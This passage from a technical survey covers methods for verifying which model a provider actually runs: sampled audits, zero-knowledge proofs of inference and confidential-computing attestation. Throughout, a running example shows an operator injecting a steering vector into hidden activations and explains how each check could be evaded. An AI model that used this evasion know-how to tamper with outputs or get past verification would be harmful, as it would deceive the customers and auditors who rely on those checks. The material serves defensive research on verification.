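An audited request covers all 80 layers, so the audit can detect v at any layer if the change moves the scores by more than ordinary noise does. But it can catch the operator only if the auditor receives a tampered answer. If the operator alters one request in 100,000, then 3,000 audits have only a 3 percent chance of including an altered one, even if the auditor's requests resemble those he alters. If he alters only questions about medical suppliers and the auditor never asks one, the audits won't catch him. Guo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the provider wants to save money or overcharge customers, cheats on at least 10 percent of requests, and can't tell the auditor from a customer. They also exclude attacks that make inference more expensive.

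### What the audits reveal and what ties down the weights

The four systems differ in how much of the model an audit exposes and in how the verifier knows which weights to use.

| System | What an audit reveals | How the verifier knows the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anchuri and colleagues | Activations and weights along the path | A commitment made after training, with openings |
| TensorCommitments | The sampled activations and their inputs | It holds a published copy |
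| Seal, Then Sample | Proofs that may leak some information about the weights | A commitment made at registration |
| IMMACULATE | The distribution of distances | A commitment made at the start |

Repeated audits can expose more of the model's weights. A path through Llama-2-7B opens roughly 800,000 weights, so about 9,000 paths could reveal the entire model if they never overlapped. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the path in zero knowledge instead of opening it, which should still be much faster than proving the whole run. Lim and Yong don't hide anything beyond what their proofs happen to conceal. The party that generated their test parameters could also know the secret behind them, so a real service would need a secure setup.

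A commitment to the weights only ensures that the provider keeps using the same ones. Anyone can check the commitment for an open-weight model by recomputing it from the published file, but customers of a secret model have to trust whoever made the commitment. Adding the same vector v after layer 45 for every token has the same effect as a bias, an ordinary kind of model parameter. A company could therefore include v in the weights before committing to them, steer every answer toward the product, and pass every audit.

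## Zero-knowledge proofs of the forward pass

An operator who changes one layer in one answer will probably escape detection under Lim and Yong's protocol, because it requires proofs of only a few layers of each run. A proof of the whole forward pass covers every step from the prompt to the answer, so detection no longer depends on which layers the verifier samples. By 2024, researchers could produce such proofs for models with billions of weights, but each proof took many minutes. In 2026, several groups reduced the proving time to tens of milliseconds per token or less.

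### What the provider proves

The provider first publishes a commitment C to the model's weights. For each request, it then proves a statement of this form:

there are weights W that match C, and F(W, x) = y

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and F is a public function that specifies every arithmetic step from x to y. The customer checks the proof using only C, x and y, and needs neither the weights nor a GPU. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a recent system of this kind, the chance of accepting a false statement is about 2⁻¹⁰³, or one in 10³¹.

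A proof is zero-knowledge if the customer learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true. Sable lacks this extra property. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits open-weight models. Zero knowledge hides nothing from the provider, who still reads the prompt. Wang (2026) notes in *NanoZK* that hiding the prompt as well would require other cryptographic methods.

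### Converting a layer to integers

A proof compares exact numbers, so the forward pass has to give the same result for the same input every time. Floating-point inference doesn't guarantee this, so the provider replaces the model with an integer version. With a scale of 256, for example, the integer version stores a weight of 0.37 as 95, the nearest whole number to 0.37 × 256 = 94.72. Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the scale twice, so the software then divides by 256 and rounds by a fixed rule.

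Sable uses 24-bit activations and rounds them to 8 bits before each matrix product. The arithmetic in its proofs wraps around at a prime p of about 2.1 billion. Numbers below p fit in a single machine word, which makes proving faster, but some sums come close to the limit. Adding 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can total 2²⁹, a quarter of p.

A sum that exceeded the prime p would let a provider cheat. If p were 17, for example, 20 and 3 would count as equal, so a provider could report 3 where the model computes 20. Solberg therefore bounds the values at every step and proves that no relation wraps around p. Earlier systems such as zkLLM use primes of about 256 bits, which leave plenty of room for large values but need several machine operations for each multiplication.

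### The sumcheck protocol

Sumcheck lets a verifier check a very long sum without adding it up. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so the protocol suits language models well. Take the small product from the example of Freivalds' check:

W = [1 2; 3 4], X = [5 6; 7 8], WX = [19 22; 43 50]

Suppose a dishonest provider again claims that the last entry is 51. The verifier holds the claimed result Y but neither W nor X.

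The verifier first reduces Y to one number. It picks random numbers r and s, here 2 and 3. It then combines the two rows with weights 1 − r and r, and the columns with weights 1 − s and s. The correct Y gives 100, and the false one gives 106.

Combining the rows of W in the same way gives (5, 6), and combining the columns of X gives (8, 10). The honest total is therefore

5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100

The provider now has to justify its total. The line 5 + k passes through 5 at k = 0 and 6 at k = 1, and the line 8 + 2k does the same for 8 and 10. An honest provider multiplies the two lines and sends the result:

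g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the total, and here 40 + 60 = 100. The dishonest provider needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, so it might send 43 + 18k + 2k².

The verifier then picks a random k, say 4. There the two lines have the values 9 and 16, so their product is 144, matching the honest polynomial. The false polynomial gives 147. The provider can't change the 9, because it has to open that value from the commitment to the weights. It could only claim that the other value is 147/9 instead of 16 (division is always exact in a finite field).

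That other value is a claim about X, which an earlier step of the model computed. The verifier checks this claim in the same way, which produces a claim about the step before that. To support a false result, the provider must therefore make a false claim at each step back to the prompt, which it can't change.

The provider avoids detection only if its false polynomial matches the correct one at the random point. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than two points, so the chance of a match is at most 2/|F|, where |F| is the number of values the verifier can draw from. In Sable, |F| is about 2¹²⁴.

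In the running example, each entry of a product is a sum of 8,192 terms. Each round of the protocol halves the number of terms, so it takes 13 rounds (8,192 = 2¹³). Freivalds' check also relies on random combinations, but its verifier needs the weights and the inputs.

The random numbers can also come from a hash of the provider's messages (the Fiat–Shamir heuristic), so that the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later. A dishonest provider could then keep retrying until it gets a favourable hash. This undermines proofs of a few sampled layers but has almost no chance of working against a full proof. A provider making a billion attempts per second for a year would have about a one in 300 trillion chance of breaking a system with an error of 2⁻¹⁰³.

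### Lookup arguments

Softmax uses exponentials, and normalisation uses square roots. Both are awkward to express with additions and multiplications, so the provider reads them from a public table that lists every allowed input with its output. A lookup argument proves that every pair the provider used is in the table.

A small table for e⁻ˣ, in hundredths, might have the rows (0, 100), (1, 37) and (2, 14). If attention compares three earlier tokens whose scores are 0, 1 and 1 below the highest, the provider looks up 100, 37 and 37. These add up to 174, so the first token gets 57 percent of the attention and the others get 21 percent each.

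To check the lookups, the verifier picks a random β and turns each pair (x, y) into the single number x + βy. Call the results a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the provider's pairs, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ for the rows of the table. The provider also states how often it used each row, here m₁ = 1, m₂ = 2 and m₃ = 0. The verifier then picks a random α and tests whether

1/(α − a₁) + 1/(α − a₂) + 1/(α − a₃) = m₁/(α − t₁) + m₂/(α − t₂) + m₃/(α − t₃)

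If the provider had used the pair (1, 47) to give the second token more attention, the left side would contain a fraction that nothing on the right can match, and the two sides would differ for almost every α. The provider commits to its pairs before it learns β and to its counts before it learns α. When the sums are long, sumcheck is used to verify them.

Wrapping also causes a problem here, because adding the same fraction p times gives zero in this arithmetic. A provider could use a false pair exactly p times without being caught. Running 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B takes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most about a billion, each with its own counts.

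NanoZK's lookup tables have 65,536 rows. For normalisation, it uses ordinary constraints to sum the squares and a lookup to get the reciprocal of the square root. For a division a/b = c, the proof checks that a = b × c. Wang found that using the tables changed perplexity by less than 0.0001.

### Why the altered run has no valid proof

A proof of layer 45 uses sumchecks for the matrix products, lookups for the nonlinear steps, and simple equations for the additions. In one of these equations, the state leaving the layer must equal the state that entered it plus the layer's updates. This equation is false in the running example because the altered state also contains v.

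Making v smaller doesn't help the operator, because the proof allows no tolerance, so changing a single number by one unit breaks the equation. The operator also can't present v as part of the weights, because the weights would no longer match the commitment.

The operator can now tamper with the activations only between one layer's proof and the next. NanoZK proves each layer separately, which needs less memory and lets many machines work in parallel. The proof for layer 45 shows that some hidden input leads to some hidden output, and the proof for layer 46 shows the same for its own input and output. If nothing ties layer 45's output to layer 46's input, the operator can prove layer 45 with the clean state h₄₅ as its output and layer 46 with h₄₅ + v as its input. All 80 proofs are then valid even though the operator has steered the answer.

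NanoZK prevents this with a commitment at each layer boundary. The proof for layer 45 includes a commitment to the layer's output, the proof for layer 46 includes a commitment to the layer's input, and the verifier checks that the two commitments are the same. Opening one commitment to both h₄₅ and h₄₅ + v would require breaking the cryptography.

The commitment must also be tied to the hidden values inside each proof. NanoZK computes its SHA-256 hashes outside the proofs because including one would add about 25,000 constraints. If each proof only carried the hash as a label, the operator could attach the same label to two different states. Each layer's proof therefore also shows that its hidden state opens a second, algebraic commitment, which the hash covers.

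The error probabilities of the separate proofs add up, but Wang's formula gives a total of only about 7 × 10⁻³⁷ for 80 layers.

NanoZK is still far too slow for large models. Wang measured complete transformer layers with hidden states of up to 128 numbers, and the largest took 94.2 seconds on a CPU. The projected time for GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, is 68 seconds per layer on a GPU. The hidden states in the running example have 8,192 numbers.

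### Where the time goes

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons why proving takes much longer than running the model. AI chips are built for low-precision matrix products, while proofs need exact arithmetic with larger numbers. The provider also has to account for every intermediate value the model computes, including each lookup. For 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers. At four bytes each, they take 2.4 terabytes, far more than a GPU can hold, so the software processes one layer at a time and recomputes values instead of storing them.

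Committing to all this data also takes time, because the provider has to encode and hash it. Speeding up one part of the proving process soon makes another part the bottleneck. If sumcheck takes 60 percent of the proving time, reducing its time to zero would make proving only 2.5 times faster.

In Xia and colleagues' tests of fine-tuning proofs, the time for opening the weight commitments stayed nearly constant from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values grew. Proving several requests together can therefore spread the work on the weights across them. Attention makes one long text slower to prove than several shorter ones of the same total length. Sable proved four sequences of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds but needed 398 seconds for a single sequence of 16,384.

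### From zkLLM to the systems of 2026

zkLLM, published in 2024, proved a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one A100. Separate proofs of this length for each token of a 500-token answer would take more than four days. Anchuri and colleagues put the usual overhead of such proofs at 1,000-fold or more, and concluded that full proofs for machine learning still appeared infeasible.

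*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated proofs by certifying the finished sequence instead of reproducing its generation step by step, which saves work for the same reason as a replay. It reports proving about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, both small models with 124 million and 270 million parameters respectively, and verifying the proofs in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the proof over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides proofs for individual operators that developers can combine for different architectures.

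The company Attestable announced much faster proofs in August 2026. Xia and colleagues list its figure of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 mebibytes, and note that the figure comes from a company blog post. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results and limits the text to 16,000 tokens.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

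The last column of the table shows the time per token divided by the number of weights, in billions, that the model uses for each token.

| System | Model | Hardware | Time per token | Per billion active weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 390 ms | 30 ms |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 700 ms | 2,600 ms |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 19 ms | 0.6 ms |
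| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 23 ms | 0.7 ms |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion active | One H100 | 9 ms | 0.6 ms |

FlashProve can handle such a large model mainly because only about 4 percent of the weights are active for any token. Per active weight, it is about as fast as Sable and Attestable, and all three are roughly 40 to 50 times faster than zkLLM. Newer GPUs account for some of the speedup.

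If these rates held for the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example, proving a 1,000-token answer would take about 45 seconds on one GPU. Lim and Yong's prototype took far longer to prove a small sample of chunks from a model that size.

### FlashProve's costs

FlashProve needs about 39 minutes to commit to the model before it can prove anything. The commitment contains random numbers that hide the weights. According to Solberg, it can serve only 688,127 batches of 24 requests, or about 16.5 million requests, before the provider has to repeat the setup.

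Each customer downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment once and then a proof of about 19 megabytes for each 1,024-token request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary computer is nearly as fast as a server. The provider needs one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and roughly 290 gigabytes of main memory, from which it streams the weights one layer at a time.

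The speed of 110 tokens per second also comes from batches of 24 requests. A full batch contains 24,576 tokens and takes about 3.7 minutes, so a customer may wait that long for the proof, even though each request accounts for only about 9 seconds of GPU time.

Anthropic compared this with vLLM running the same model in an 8-bit format on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long across all runs and 94 times as long at the heaviest load. The comparison covers only prompt processing (prefill), which Karvonen and colleagues estimate is three to five times faster than generating an answer (decoding). If that estimate is right, proving a long answer takes roughly 14 to 31 times as much GPU time as generating it.

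Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. That is too much to spend on every chat message, but perhaps not on a medical or legal question.

Anthropic reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). By Anthropic's figures, FlashProve would be more than 5,000 times faster per token. Anthropic also reports that Attestable reaches 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, and notes that the company hasn't published its code.

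### One token or the whole reply

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. It shows that the committed model would choose this token next, given the text in the window, but does not check the rest of the window.

With this default, the operator in the running example could avoid detection using the same trick that defeats activation fingerprints. He could steer the answer, then prove the next token from a clean pass over the finished text.

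FlashProve has an optional policy that checks every token of the reply. One pass over the text produces the scores at every position, so the extra checks take little compute. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic measured no difference in speed. But this policy accepts some tokens that aren't the model's first choice.

A FlashProve proof also doesn't establish that the reply is complete. Solberg notes that a truncated reply passes as a complete, shorter one. If the model wrote that a drug is safe except for patients with kidney disease, a provider could cut off the exception and still have a valid proof. Sable's proofs cover every generated token, the stopping rule, and random sampling from a seed that the provider can't choose.

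The 1,024-token window has to hold both the prompt and the reply, so a long clinical record wouldn't fit. Sable handles 16,384 tokens, and at that length attention makes up about half the work.

Commercial services often add instructions that customers never see. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that existing full proof systems don't account for these hidden prompts or hidden reasoning. A provider using such a system would have to disclose the hidden text as part of x or prove a different computation from the one it ran.

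### Floating-point replies don't match

The integer model in the proof differs somewhat from the model providers normally serve. FlashProve uses a third party's 4-bit version of Maverick's weights. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the top token from FlashProve's model differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7 percent.

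Such differences add up over a reply. If each token had a 6.8 percent chance of differing, independently of the others, a 200-token reply would match at every token less than once in a million times. The true odds may be better, because a model's own replies are probably easier for it to predict than Wikipedia text. But Ticong reports that when Anthropic scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. Anthropic didn't produce full proofs for these replies.

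An honest provider who serves the floating-point model therefore can't rely on strict proofs. To use them, it has to serve the integer model with greedy decoding. The loss in quality may be acceptable, since Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the 16-bit originals on tests of general knowledge and school maths. But customers who want varied answers would lose random sampling, which FlashProve doesn't check.

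The alternative is to loosen the scoring rule, but this again gives the operator some freedom to alter the output. In the example used for Token-DiFR, the clean model scored the rival product at 5.0 and the favoured one at 4.2. A strict rule accepts only the rival, while a rule that accepts any token within one point of the best also accepts the favoured product. The arithmetic in the proof is still exact, but the proof now shows only that the committed model scored each token within the allowed margin. A provider could even have generated the text with a different model, as long as the committed one scored each token highly enough. This would not save the provider money, because the proof takes far more computation than the answer.

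Song argues for proving the floating-point computation itself. His system, FlashProve-Next, checks a random sample of the computation against limits on rounding error, and it rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix products. He also sees a privacy problem in strict integer proofs. If a provider sometimes fails to produce a proof, each failure depends on hidden activations and so reveals information about them.

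But with the default thresholds in FlashProve-Next, a provider could replace almost half the tokens of every reply and still pass. Lowering the thresholds from 50 to 10 percent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, with a similar increase in proving time. Even at 50 percent, proving a reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. Song also excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has done the full computation, which is what the operator in the running example does.

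### The formal proof and the running code

Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge. These proofs apply to the protocol as written in Lean. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

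FlashProve has two verifiers. The slow one is written in Lean, and the team proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast one is written in C++ and has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. A bug in the fast verifier could make it accept a false proof, so a customer might want to run the slow one as well when the answer is important.

The software that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee either. A bug in it can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could reveal something about the weights. The model's architecture is already public. Song notes that the team hasn't yet formalised zero knowledge for batches, and the published speeds come from batches. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights, and this version doesn't address that risk.

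FlashProve's repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

### Which model was committed

A valid proof shows that an answer came from the committed weights, but not that the committed model is safe, accurate or unbiased. A company can commit to a model with a hidden flaw and still produce a valid proof for every harmful answer.

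The commitment doesn't show that the model is as capable as its size suggests. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider sets the weights of a large public architecture to zeros or other simple patterns. The computation becomes trivial, but every proof is still valid because the answers do come from the committed weights.

Someone therefore has to connect the commitment to a model that people have examined. For a closed model, outside evaluators could request proofs during testing, and customers could later check that their own proofs use the same commitment. The hospital group in the running example would then know it was using the model the evaluators had tested, but would still have to ask whether those tests covered how the model recommends suppliers.

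## Running the model inside confidential computing hardware

Proving a whole forward pass still takes many times as much GPU time as computing it. Confidential computing avoids the proof by blocking the machine owner's access to the running model. The processor and GPU create a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area designed to stop even an administrator with full control of the operating system from reading or changing its memory and code. Slalom used a small enclave and left the matrix products to an unprotected GPU, but current hardware can protect the entire run.

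On the CPU side, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, which runs its own operating system in memory that the processor encrypts. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA added a matching GPU mode with its Hopper generation (the H100) and kept it in Blackwell (the B200). NVIDIA has published few details of how the mode works, but in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the H100's design by modifying the open-source parts of its driver and recording what passed between the CPU and the GPU.

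### From the network to the GPU and back

Suppose the third host in the running example has one H100. The host's 20 layers take up about 35 of the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory. The hidden states from layer 40 arrive over an encrypted connection that ends inside the host's confidential virtual machine.

The virtual machine decrypts the data into its private memory, which the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Sources disagree about whether the hardware would detect changes to this memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that it detects corruption and replay, in which an attacker restores an old encrypted value. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) says that memory encryption lost both integrity and replay protection in the move from PC chips to server chips. The two statements may concern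 different attackers, because a processor can block a hypervisor's writes without detecting changes made through equipment attached to the memory. *TEE.fail* is the better guide to physical attacks, because Asad and Grunseid took the security guarantees as given and measured only performance.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine encrypts the hidden states again and puts them in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches them over the PCIe link, checks an authentication tag, and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. An administrator can see and alter the encrypted data in transit, but altered data fails the check. An old message sent again also fails, because both ends count the messages on each channel.

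The H100 stores hidden states in its memory as plaintext and relies on access control to protect them. A firewall stops the host from reading or writing the protected region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4 million register positions from the host, 7.94 percent returned a nonzero value in normal mode, compared with 0.02 percent (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. NVIDIA hasn't documented what all of these 1,042 do. The firewall is meant to stop attackers who come in through the server's management controller, one of the routes in Eclypsium's demonstration, but not someone who opens the GPU package and probes the memory inside, which would probably destroy the chip.

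The GPU then runs layers 41 to 60. The output of layer 45, which the operator wants to change, never leaves the GPU. The output of layer 60 goes back through the staging buffer and on to the fourth host.

If a host splits each layer across several GPUs, partial results also cross NVLink, the fast connection between them. Hopper's multi-GPU mode encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed, so someone able to tap or alter NVLink could change activations in the middle of a layer. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic as well.

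| Where the hidden state is | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Private CPU memory | Encrypted, with disputed integrity protection | The same |
| Staging buffer and PCIe link | Encrypted and integrity-protected | The same |
| GPU memory | Plaintext behind access control | Reportedly encrypted, but not independently tested |
| NVLink | Unencrypted | Encrypted |

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) make the claim about Blackwell's memory in *Confidential LLM Inference*, but they could not rent a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode to test it. Asad and Grunseid say generally that the B200 keeps data encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what is encrypted includes only PCIe copies, commands and NVLink traffic.

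PCIe link protection also has gaps. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its control messages to the GPU but leaves the queue information around them in plaintext. A hostile host could use this to reorder, repeat or drop control messages, though Gu and colleagues did not show that this would change a model's output. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

They also couldn't inspect the path that carries the hidden states, because it runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for GPU computing. They saw CUDA request the right encryption keys and inferred the rest. A measurement by Asad and Grunseid supports this inference. They recorded 8.44 gibibytes passing through the decryption software while a B200 sent 8.25 gibibytes to the CPU.

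### How the hardware proves its state

A customer can't see from outside whether any of this protection is on. Attestation provides the evidence in two signed reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. Gu and colleagues traced the GPU's procedure:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device key, into the GPU and signs a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine.
2. At start-up, the GPU checks the signatures on its firmware. It then derives an attestation key from its secret and from hashes of the firmware, called measurements. The device key signs a certificate for this new key.
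3. A program inside the confidential virtual machine collects the chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so a corrupted driver can't substitute a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. The GPU sends a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
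5. The program downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for that driver and firmware and compares them with the report. A mismatch means that the GPU isn't in the expected state.
6. If everything matches, the virtual machine's user can let the GPU start work.

The CPU's report covers the software loaded into the virtual machine at launch, and a chain of certificates links the report to the processor's manufacturer. The customer needs this report as well because the program that checks the GPU runs inside the virtual machine, so its result can't be trusted if the virtual machine is fake.

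The customer can encrypt the prompt, or the model's owner can encrypt the weights, and withhold the key until both attestation reports pass. If the operator loads different software, the machine can't decrypt its input. Asad and Grunseid say that the GPU also releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. Gu and colleagues say that the driver negotiates these keys during start-up, and that the virtual machine's user decides after the check whether to let the GPU accept work. In both accounts, sensitive data can stay off the GPU until the GPU has passed attestation.

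### What a valid report leaves open

A measurement identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is trustworthy. Suppose the operator in the running example builds the virtual machine's disk image and includes a few lines of code that add v after layer 45. If the customer's list of approved images contains this image's hash, the report will match the list. The hardware then protects the altered program, even from inspection.

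The GPU's report wouldn't reveal the change either. It covers the firmware, driver and configuration, but the code that adds v is an ordinary GPU program that the virtual machine sends later. Only the CPU's report can cover that code, and only if the measured image contains it.

The customer therefore needs a reason to trust the software that the hash identifies. The strongest is a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the published source code and get exactly the same image. Reviewers can then search the source for code that alters hidden states. If the provider keeps its software secret, the customer has to rely on an auditor or on the provider's word.

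Even if an image is well reviewed, data loaded after launch can allow tampering. For example, an inference engine might have a legitimate steering feature that reads its vectors from a settings file. If the measurements cover the engine but not the file, the operator can put v in the file. The operator could also change the weights, so the measured software has to check the weight file's hash before loading it. If an intruder exploits a bug in the virtual machine after launch, the launch measurement stays the same. Gu and colleagues note that whoever compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds the keys and controls what the GPU runs.

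### Four protected hosts, or three

Suppose all four hosts run a reviewed image that contains no such code and accepts no steering vectors, and each checks the next host's report before sending it hidden states. The third host's operator can't add v to the program without changing its measurement. He can't reach layer 45's output in GPU memory from the host, and any change to the data on the PCIe link or the network fails an integrity check.

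If the hardware works as intended, confidential computing stops the attack regardless of the size of v or how many tokens it affects. The customer doesn't need a tolerance for numerical noise or a random sample of layers. But unlike a cryptographic proof, the guarantee has no error bound. It depends on the manufacturers, the reviewers and the security of the chips.

If only the third host lacks protection, its operator can add v as before, and the fourth host will correctly run the approved software on the altered states. The customer then receives three valid reports and a steered answer. A report from the machine that takes the customer's requests would be even less informative, because it doesn't cover the machines behind it.

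The three protected hosts still make the remaining check easier. The second host can sign the hidden states it sends, and the fourth can sign those it receives. Attested software produces both signatures, so a verifier can trust them and replay only layers 41 to 60, a quarter of the model, with the usual tolerance for rounding.

Connections between protected hosts are slower than usual because data has to travel from the GPU through the CPU at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues report a maximum of 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without protection. This hardly matters in the running example, where the hidden states for a 1,000-token prompt take up about 16 megabytes, so each handover would take roughly 5 milliseconds instead of less than one. Splitting every layer across machines would be much slower, because the machines would have to exchange data at each layer.

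### Measured overheads

Published figures for the loss of speed range from almost nothing to about 40 percent.

| Measured by | Hardware and models | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama2 7B | 4 to 8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15 and 17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100, switching among three models | 31 to 41% |
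| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | 1.5% or about 3% |

The 4 to 8 percent loss applies to a small model running in vLLM on a rented Microsoft Azure machine. The loss shrank as the batch or the prompt grew.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026) is the source for the second row. It reports gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, calculated relative to the protected speed. Relative to the unprotected speed, which the other rows use, Mistral-7B's speed fell by 15 percent, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's fell by 17 percent.

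Wang, Waqas and Smith also report that the time to the first token rose by 21.8 and 27.8 percent. Those figures are a poor guide to the delay in an ordinary conversation, because Mistral received 10 requests per second, although in a separate test the same setup completed only about 1.5. The average wait was 280 seconds without protection and 341 seconds with it, and users would have spent most of that time in a queue. Qwen reached its limit sooner in confidential mode, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40, which is a more useful finding for an operator. They did not measure what caused the slowdown, and they ran the tests with Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the machine, switched off.

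*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a service that repeatedly replaces the model on its GPU. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without confidential computing, so turning the protection on reduced throughput by 31 to 41 percent. Inference speed didn't change. Nearly all the difference came from loading models, because every weight has to pass through the encrypted staging buffer. With protection, 50 percent of requests finished within 40 seconds, compared with 70 percent without it.

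A service that loads one model and keeps it loaded goes through this delay only once. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid measured loading speeds of 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 51.6 gigabytes per second without it. Each host in the running example would need 3.5 to 10 seconds to load its layers, instead of less than one second.

### Why the same GPU loses 1 percent or 39

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits from low slowdown figures, but they also published the high ones and traced the delays to communication. The arithmetic on the GPU ran at almost full speed.

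One delay affects every command the CPU sends to the GPU. Encrypting the command channel raised the time per command from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. When vLLM generated text with Qwen3.5-9B, each step needed about 185 commands, so the extra time came to

185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

The step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it, which matches. Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a whole step in advance as a CUDA graph and submitting it as one command. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41-fold to 1.04-fold. Larger batches also help, because protection adds roughly the same delay to a step even when the step does more work. That would explain why Chrapek and colleagues saw the performance loss shrink as batch size grew.

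A larger loss of throughput comes from the GPU sitting idle between steps. After each step, the server copies the new token from the GPU to the CPU, and inference engines normally start the next step while this happens. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the engine, so the GPU has to wait. This reduced Qwen3-8B's throughput by 34 to 39 percent on an unmodified version of SGLang. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removed nearly all of the loss. With patches like this, Qwen2.5-72B lost a median of 1.2 percent of its throughput across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, and 6.5 percent in the worst one.

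When a model runs on several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can't remove. It reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent, depending on the type of transfer. The model's slowdown depends on how often its GPUs exchange data. MiniMax-M2.7 ran about 3 percent slower when eight GPUs shared each layer and 1.5 percent slower when four did.

Those results are for answers of 2,048 tokens. With the same prompt length and answers of 256 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4 percent, because processing the prompt sends a lot of data over NVLink at once and a short answer leaves little time to offset the slowdown. A hospital that submits long records and asks for short answers should expect a larger loss than the headline 1 to 3 percent. Single runs also varied by about 2 percentage points, so small differences in these tests mean little.

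Letting the GPU access the virtual machine's private memory directly, over a hardware-encrypted PCIe link, could eventually remove some of the delay. Linux gained initial support for this in February 2026, but according to the driver notes that Gu and colleagues cite, Hopper and Blackwell both still use the staging buffer.

An operator can also run the model entirely inside CPU TEEs, so that hidden states never cross a PCIe link or enter unencrypted GPU memory. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 this way and measured throughput losses of about 5 to 11 percent on one processor. For a 7-billion-parameter model with small batches, a confidential GPU could cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU. But with a 70-billion-parameter model, the CPUs took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than most people read.

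### TEE.fail and the attestation keys

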